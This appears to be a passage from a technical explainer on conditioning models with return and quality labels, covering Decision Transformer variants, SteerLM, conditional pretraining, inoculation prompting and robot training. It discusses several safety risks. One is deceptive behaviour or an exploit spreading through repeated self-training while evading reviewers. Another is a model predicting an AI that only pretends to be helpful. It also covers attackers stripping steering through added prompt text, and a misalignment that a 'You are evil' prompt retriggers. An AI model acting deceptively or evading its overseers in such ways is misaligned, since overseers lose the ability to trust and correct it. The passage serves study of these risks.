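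A model can also match its training data closely on average and still behave differently in important cases. Marks noted that deception may require only a small change from ordinary behaviour, so a model that fits its data well might still deceive.

The safety benefit comes with weaker performance. A top-tenth quantilizer selects about as strongly as making ten attempts and keeping the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds this gain small for what it requires and expects larger models with longer training to do better. Asking a model to act like a very capable agent would improve performance more, but it gives up the limit on harm relative to normal human behaviour and draws on riskier actions, some of which may come from deceptive agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure, because weakening optimisation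 restricts planning and execution everywhere instead of only where they are dangerous.

These objections make quantilizers unattractive as an addition to a model that already imitates people. They are weaker against the original proposal, which compared quantilizers with agents that maximise without imitating anyone.

### When the model learns from its own behaviour

An imitator can't do much better than the best behaviour in its data. To overcome this, Marks proposed letting the model act, adding its new trajectories to the data and training it again. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, had already built such a system. Its training data starts with the highest-return trajectories from the log. After each episode, the system labels the new trajectory with the return it actually obtained, adds it to the data and removes the oldest trajectory. If the data has room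 for 1,000 trajectories, none of the original ones remain after 1,000 episodes. The training also keeps the model's actions somewhat random, so that it can discover behaviour that isn't in the log.

On data from a half-trained hopping robot, the score rose from 67.0 to 97.5 after 200,000 further steps. The total score over eight tasks with running, hopping and walking robots was 605, compared with 598 for implicit Q-learning, which had started with a higher score.

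The return input became less useful during online training. Before this phase, the hopping robot's achieved return rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale. Afterwards, the achieved return stopped rising once the target reached about 0.1, so nearly every target produced the same good performance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. An operator who relies on a moderate target to keep the agent's behaviour moderate would lose that control during online training.

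Marks was most interested in a version whose target is always a high percentile of the returns observed so far. Zheng and colleagues tried a similar rule for collecting new episodes with the hopping robot. This rule did worse than a fixed target of twice an expert's return, and higher percentiles did better than lower ones.

Repeated training also weakens the guarantee on harm, because the previous round's behaviour becomes the trusted distribution for the next. Suppose the agent from the example always requests the top tenth and then trains only on its own output. The exploit's share rises from 1% to 10% in the first round and to 100% in the second.

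Marks suggested keeping a fixed share of human data, such as half. In the example, keeping half delays the takeover by only one round, as the exploit's share goes from 10% to 55% and then to 100%. If the agent requests the top fraction $q$, the human share must exceed $1 - q$ to prevent a takeover. With 95% human data and $q = 0.1$, the exploit's share settles at 19%.

Marks also argued that new behaviour would spread slowly and unevenly, so people would have time to notice it and give negative feedback. An exploit that begins at one in a million needs six rounds to take over. But people who check 1,000 trajectories per round can't expect to see it until it appears in about one in 1,000, which leaves them three rounds. They also have to recognise it, which is hardest when the exploit is to deceive them. A larger store of past trajectories would slow the spread and give people more time.

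Marks proposed testing whether an online agent finds a known exploit in the game Qbert that gives unlimited points, and whether it adopts the exploit suddenly or gradually. Zheng and colleagues measured returns, so an agent that found such an exploit would appear to have improved.

### Requests to more capable predictors

Hubinger and colleagues examine the same strategy for much more capable models. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world and try to get useful work from it by conditioning it on observations, such as the start of a research paper by a human expert. The model continues the text by inferring what probably produced it. If the request is for work no person could do, the most probable author may be an AI system, possibly one with harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking only for what people could achieve.

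A return input lets an operator request a precise level of performance, which makes it easier to stay below the level at which the predictions become dangerous. But the operator can just as easily request a return far above any in the data, which is why Hubinger and colleagues consider Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly. The small models tested so far don't show this danger, because they mostly can't do much better than their data.

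Hubinger and colleagues also see particular risks in training a predictor on its own output, as Online Decision Transformer does. Training on more AI-generated text or behaviour makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would do rather than what a person would do. Its predictions about itself can also become self-fulfilling.

Marks conceded that imitation does little to prevent a model from forming goals of its own during training. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about models trained only to predict, because prediction is a simple objective and a model may be more likely to learn it as intended. They are less confident about a model that has been trained further with rewards and may no longer be a predictor.

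Even if a model trained with reward is a predictor, the reward may not determine what it predicts. Training a model to be helpful could lead it to predict a helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. A return label is ambiguous in the same way. The faulty sensor at the office door gives a return of 15 both to a driver who delivered the parcel and to one who only touched the door, so a robot asked for 15 may imitate either.

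## Quality labels as inputs to language models and robots

Text from the internet includes insults, home addresses and careless code, and a language model trained on it learns to produce them. Developers can delete the bad text, but then the model can't learn useful things from it, such as grammar. They can also keep all the text, label each piece by its quality, and give the model the good label when it is in use, as Decision Transformer does with poor trajectories. Some robotics researchers now do the same with recordings of clumsy and failed attempts.

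### Three labelling schemes for text

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) adapts Decision Transformer to make the language model GPT-2 less offensive. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a classifier scores each one for toxicity. A program sorts the continuations by score into five equal groups and gives each group its own token. The model then trains on all five groups, with the group's token before each text and a penalty for moving away from the original model. After training, the model writes new continuations with the token for the least toxic group as input. The program adds these to the pool and sorts it again, and the cycle repeats.

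Each model generated 25 continuations for each test prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic was 52% for the original GPT-2, 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs an additional value model. Quark's text was also closer to the original's in *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, and the original scored 11.3, Quark 12.5 and PPO 14.3.

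Toxicity fell from the worst token to the best at every stage of training, so the model responds to the label. But toxicity under every token, including the worst, also fell as training went on. A token stands for a rank within the current pool, and all the new text comes from requests for the best rank, so the worst fifth of the pool probably became less toxic. An operator therefore couldn't rely on any token to produce a fixed level of toxicity.

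When Lu and colleagues trained on only the best fifth of the examples, the chance of a toxic continuation dropped to 1.4%, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the wording became much less varied. The poorer examples had apparently helped keep the model fluent, much as the lost trips in the hospital example are still useful for learning to steer.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added quality labels from the start of training. They automatically scored each sentence for toxicity or personal information, or each line of Python for style, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of this text. With the "good" marker as input, the generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training.

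The researchers compared this method, *conditional training*, with four other ways of using the same scores, including deleting the worst documents and giving better text more weight. Only conditional training offered one of the best compromises between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. It matched ordinary training on a reading test but did worse on a programming test, and its text was less varied. Labels worked better when they were present throughout training. On the personal information task, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels from the start and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half.

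*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single label with seven, each from 0 to 9, for attributes such as quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. One model learns from human ratings to predict these numbers, then labels further conversations. A second model, with 43 billion parameters, learns to write a response given the user's message and the numbers. The second model then writes new responses with quality set to 9, the first model labels them, and the second model is trained again on the labelled responses.

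GPT-4 judged this model's answers to 80 test questions and gave them 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. The best evidence that the labels help comes from an earlier stage of the work, where a model trained on the human-rated conversations without labels scored 79.7%, and one trained the same way but with the human ratings as labels scored 96.2%.

These scores come from one favourable setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. Dong and colleagues also varied the toxicity setting on 100 provocative prompts.

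| Toxicity requested | Average toxicity score of the responses (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Scores rise with the requested value, but only by four hundredths of the scale from the lowest request to the highest. *HelpSteer2* (2024) suggests a likely reason, which is that SteerLM's training does not enforce that a response has the requested attributes. The same is true of Decision Transformer, which never acts during training. A revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards those that better match the request.

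When the user asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. On this single prompt, the setting fails the test of independence, because the lower values produced a false statement about the model's abilities. Training with labels can also make a model's text worse overall. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM, which gathered responses differently from the original, drifted far from its starting model and reached a very large perplexity.

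### When the label is missing or the text contradicts it

Conditionally trained models did somewhat worse than ordinary ones at predicting text written by GPT-3. In *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak conjectures that this is because the text lacked the markers the models had always seen in training. The models also learn to predict the markers along with the text, so a model could write one good sentence, predict that the next marker is "bad", and then write a bad sentence. To prevent this, the program set the probability of both markers to zero while the model was writing in the tests on toxicity and personal information.

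A prompt can also counteract the label. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that provoke bad output. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal information, but its scores worsened with each round and did not level off.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain how earlier text gains this influence. Let $f$ be the kind of text, such as polite or rude. An ordinary language model has to infer it from the earlier text $h$ before it can predict the next word $w$:

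$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_f P(f \mid h)\,P(w \mid f, h)$$

Whoever writes the earlier text controls the first factor, so a few rude sentences make further rudeness more likely. If $f$ is an input, an ideal model doesn't need to infer it, and that factor disappears. A real network may still infer $f$ from the text, just as Decision Transformer seems to infer from recent history which policy is acting.

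Their model, Mancelle-3B, has two features that discourage this. The labels enter through a separate network, which the text-writing network can read but can't change. The training documents are also spliced together from different sources, so earlier text is less useful for predicting what comes next and the label helps more. The 844 labels describe content rather than quality, and are derived from features that researchers found inside another language model. For each stretch of roughly 256 tokens, the program marks some labels as present and some as absent. If the operator supplies no labels, the model uses its own prediction of the labels for the next stretch.

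To test this design, Castillo and colleagues steered each model towards a concept and let an attacker try to remove that concept from the reply by adding text to the user's instruction. The table compares Mancelle-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size that they fine-tuned to follow requests in its prompt. The first attacker is a language model that proposes and revises its text, the second is a model trained for this attack, and the third optimises artificial tokens using the target model's internals.

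| How the request enters | Concept score kept, first attacker | Concepts removed, second attacker | Concept score kept, third attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel (Mancelle-3B) | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| SteerLM-style labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Without an attacker, the instruction in the prompt steered more strongly than Mancelle's channel, so the channel's advantage is resistance to contrary text. The two models differ in more than the channel, but a smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Under attack, a 400-million-parameter model with the channel kept a concept score of at least 1.25 out of 2, while an ordinary model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data, kept at most 0.83.

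Attacks that directly changed the network's internal values weakened the channel about as much as other methods. Castillo and colleagues also note that an attacker might use the text to manipulate the labels that the model predicts for itself. They estimate that labelling a dataset large enough to train on without repetition would take about half as much computing as the training.

### Labels that are present only in training

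*Inoculation prompting* uses the same mechanism in the opposite way. The developer takes training examples that contain an unwanted behaviour and adds an instruction asking for that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

A language model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction) during this training that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model behaved normally with no system prompt or with one instructing it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

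The instruction "You are evil" easily brought the malicious behaviour back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect. The training had linked the behaviour to the instruction instead of removing it, and prompts that merely resembled the training situation could also trigger it.

Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tests the explanation that if an instruction already makes the model behave like the training examples, training has little left to change, so the model's behaviour without the instruction stays the same. In a toy experiment, the example responses were playful and brief, and the instructions during training asked for brief responses. The model became almost as playful as it did when trained with neutral instructions, but learned almost none of the brevity.

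How strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted how much of that trait the model showed by default afterwards. If the instruction brought out more of the trait than the examples contained, training could even shift the model's default behavior away from the trait. Developers therefore need to match the instruction to their data.

### Training a robot to do better than expected

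Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, brought quality labels to large robot models at the company Physical Intelligence. Their starting point is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Their method, RECAP, labels each action by its advantage, a choice that had already worked better than return labels in the reward-conditioned policies of 2019. It works as follows:

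1. *Collect attempts.* The robot tries the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. *Train a value model.* The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty if the attempt ends in failure. A separate network learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, the return that followed in the records.
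3. *Judge the actions.* The program compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value model expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If $A_t$ exceeds a threshold, the action's label is positive. For practice on a particular task, $N$ is 50, and the threshold usually makes about 40% of the robot's own data positive. Expert corrections are always labeled positive.

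4. *Train the policy.* The words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" follow the instruction, and the robot model learns to predict the recorded actions. The program leaves the label out 30% of the time.
5. *Request the positive label.* The robot acts with "Advantage: positive" in its input, and its new attempts join the data for the next round.

The tasks included making a double espresso, folding varied laundry and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. On espresso and varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test, a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing up, which the robot had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

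These gains come from the labels together with more practice and, in some tasks, expert corrections. A comparison on T-shirts and shorts isolates the effect of the labels better, because Amin and colleagues used the same data to train with two other methods. One gave more weight to actions with a high advantage, and the other was a version of PPO. Both achieved far fewer successes per hour than RECAP.

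The experiments provide less evidence about the label as a control. They all request the positive label, so they don't show what the robot does when asked for "negative". The label is sometimes missing in training, so the same network can also act without it, as *ExToken* (2026) notes in its description of RECAP. An operator can use both versions to exaggerate the label's effect, as Decision Diffuser does. Amin and colleagues found that too much exaggeration can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and make them too aggressive, so they mainly adjusted the threshold for a positive label instead. For T-shirts and shorts, where imitating good demonstrations gave a reliable but slow robot, they counted only the top 10% of the data as positive. The threshold has to be set before training, so an operator can't change it later by entering a different label.

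### Why judging each action reduces the role of luck

In the hospital log with the closed courtyard, 76 of 100 trips took the corridor and returned 12, another 19 took the corridor but were delayed by a crowd and returned 11, and five took the ramp and returned 11. The average return from the depot is 11.76. If the advantage label compares a trip's whole return with that average, the 19 delayed trips and the five ramp trips all get $11 - 11.76 = -0.76$. The decision to enter the corridor then gets a negative label on 19 trips only because of a crowd that came later.

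Now suppose the crowd always gathers near the far end, and the program looks only two minutes ahead. By then the robot has lost two points and is at a place in the corridor with an average remaining return of 13.8. Entering the corridor therefore gets

$$-2 + 13.8 - 11.76 = 0.04$$

on all 95 trips, whether or not a crowd appears later. Entering the ramp still gets −0.76. With a threshold of zero, the label now separates the two decisions correctly, because the value model has replaced the luck of each trip with an average.

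Luck within the two-minute window still affects the label. When the robot meets the crowd, its actions get a negative label although the driver did nothing wrong. In the one-move gambling game, the whole outcome falls inside the window, so a winning gamble gets the same advantage as the safe play that also returns 1. A model asked for "positive" would copy both. Removing this luck would require computing the label from a Q-function. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could do better, but chose the simpler estimate because it was reliable. In the first stage of training, on recordings of many tasks, they extended the window to the end of the episode, which leaves all later luck in the label.

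The label is also less likely than a target return to become impossible to meet. When a trolley blocked the hall, the delivery robot's target rose to 18, which no trip from there had ever achieved. Doing better than usual is rarely impossible, because in most situations some recorded actions turned out better than average. But the label can't specify a particular return, such as 12.

The separate value model that this approach requires also defines the objective. In RECAP, it estimates how soon the robot will finish in a way that people mark as a success. If a laundry wanted its clothes handled more gently, and its raters had not considered that, it would need new success marks, a new value model, new labels and a retrained policy. Switching the label to "negative" would not help, because the label only changes how well the robot does the same task by the existing measure, and "negative"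 asks for a worse result.

### More labels in one robot

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* extended the yes-or-no label to a detailed prompt. The prompt can state the quality and speed of the performance, and it can include a picture of how things should look at the end of the current step. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them by default. The training data included experience gathered by RECAP's specialist robots, so one model could learn from all of them. On the laundry, espresso and box tasks, the model matched the specialists' success rates and sometimes completed more tasks per hour.

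The instruction and the picture specify what to do, which a quality label can't. How well the robot follows them still depends on its experience. The company had collected no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

The speed label reintroduces something close to a target return, because an operator can enter the desired episode length, and under RECAP's reward of −1 per step, the length of a successful attempt determines its return. Physical Intelligence compares the new model's success rates and throughput with those of the specialists, but doesn't report how closely actual task times follow the requested times.
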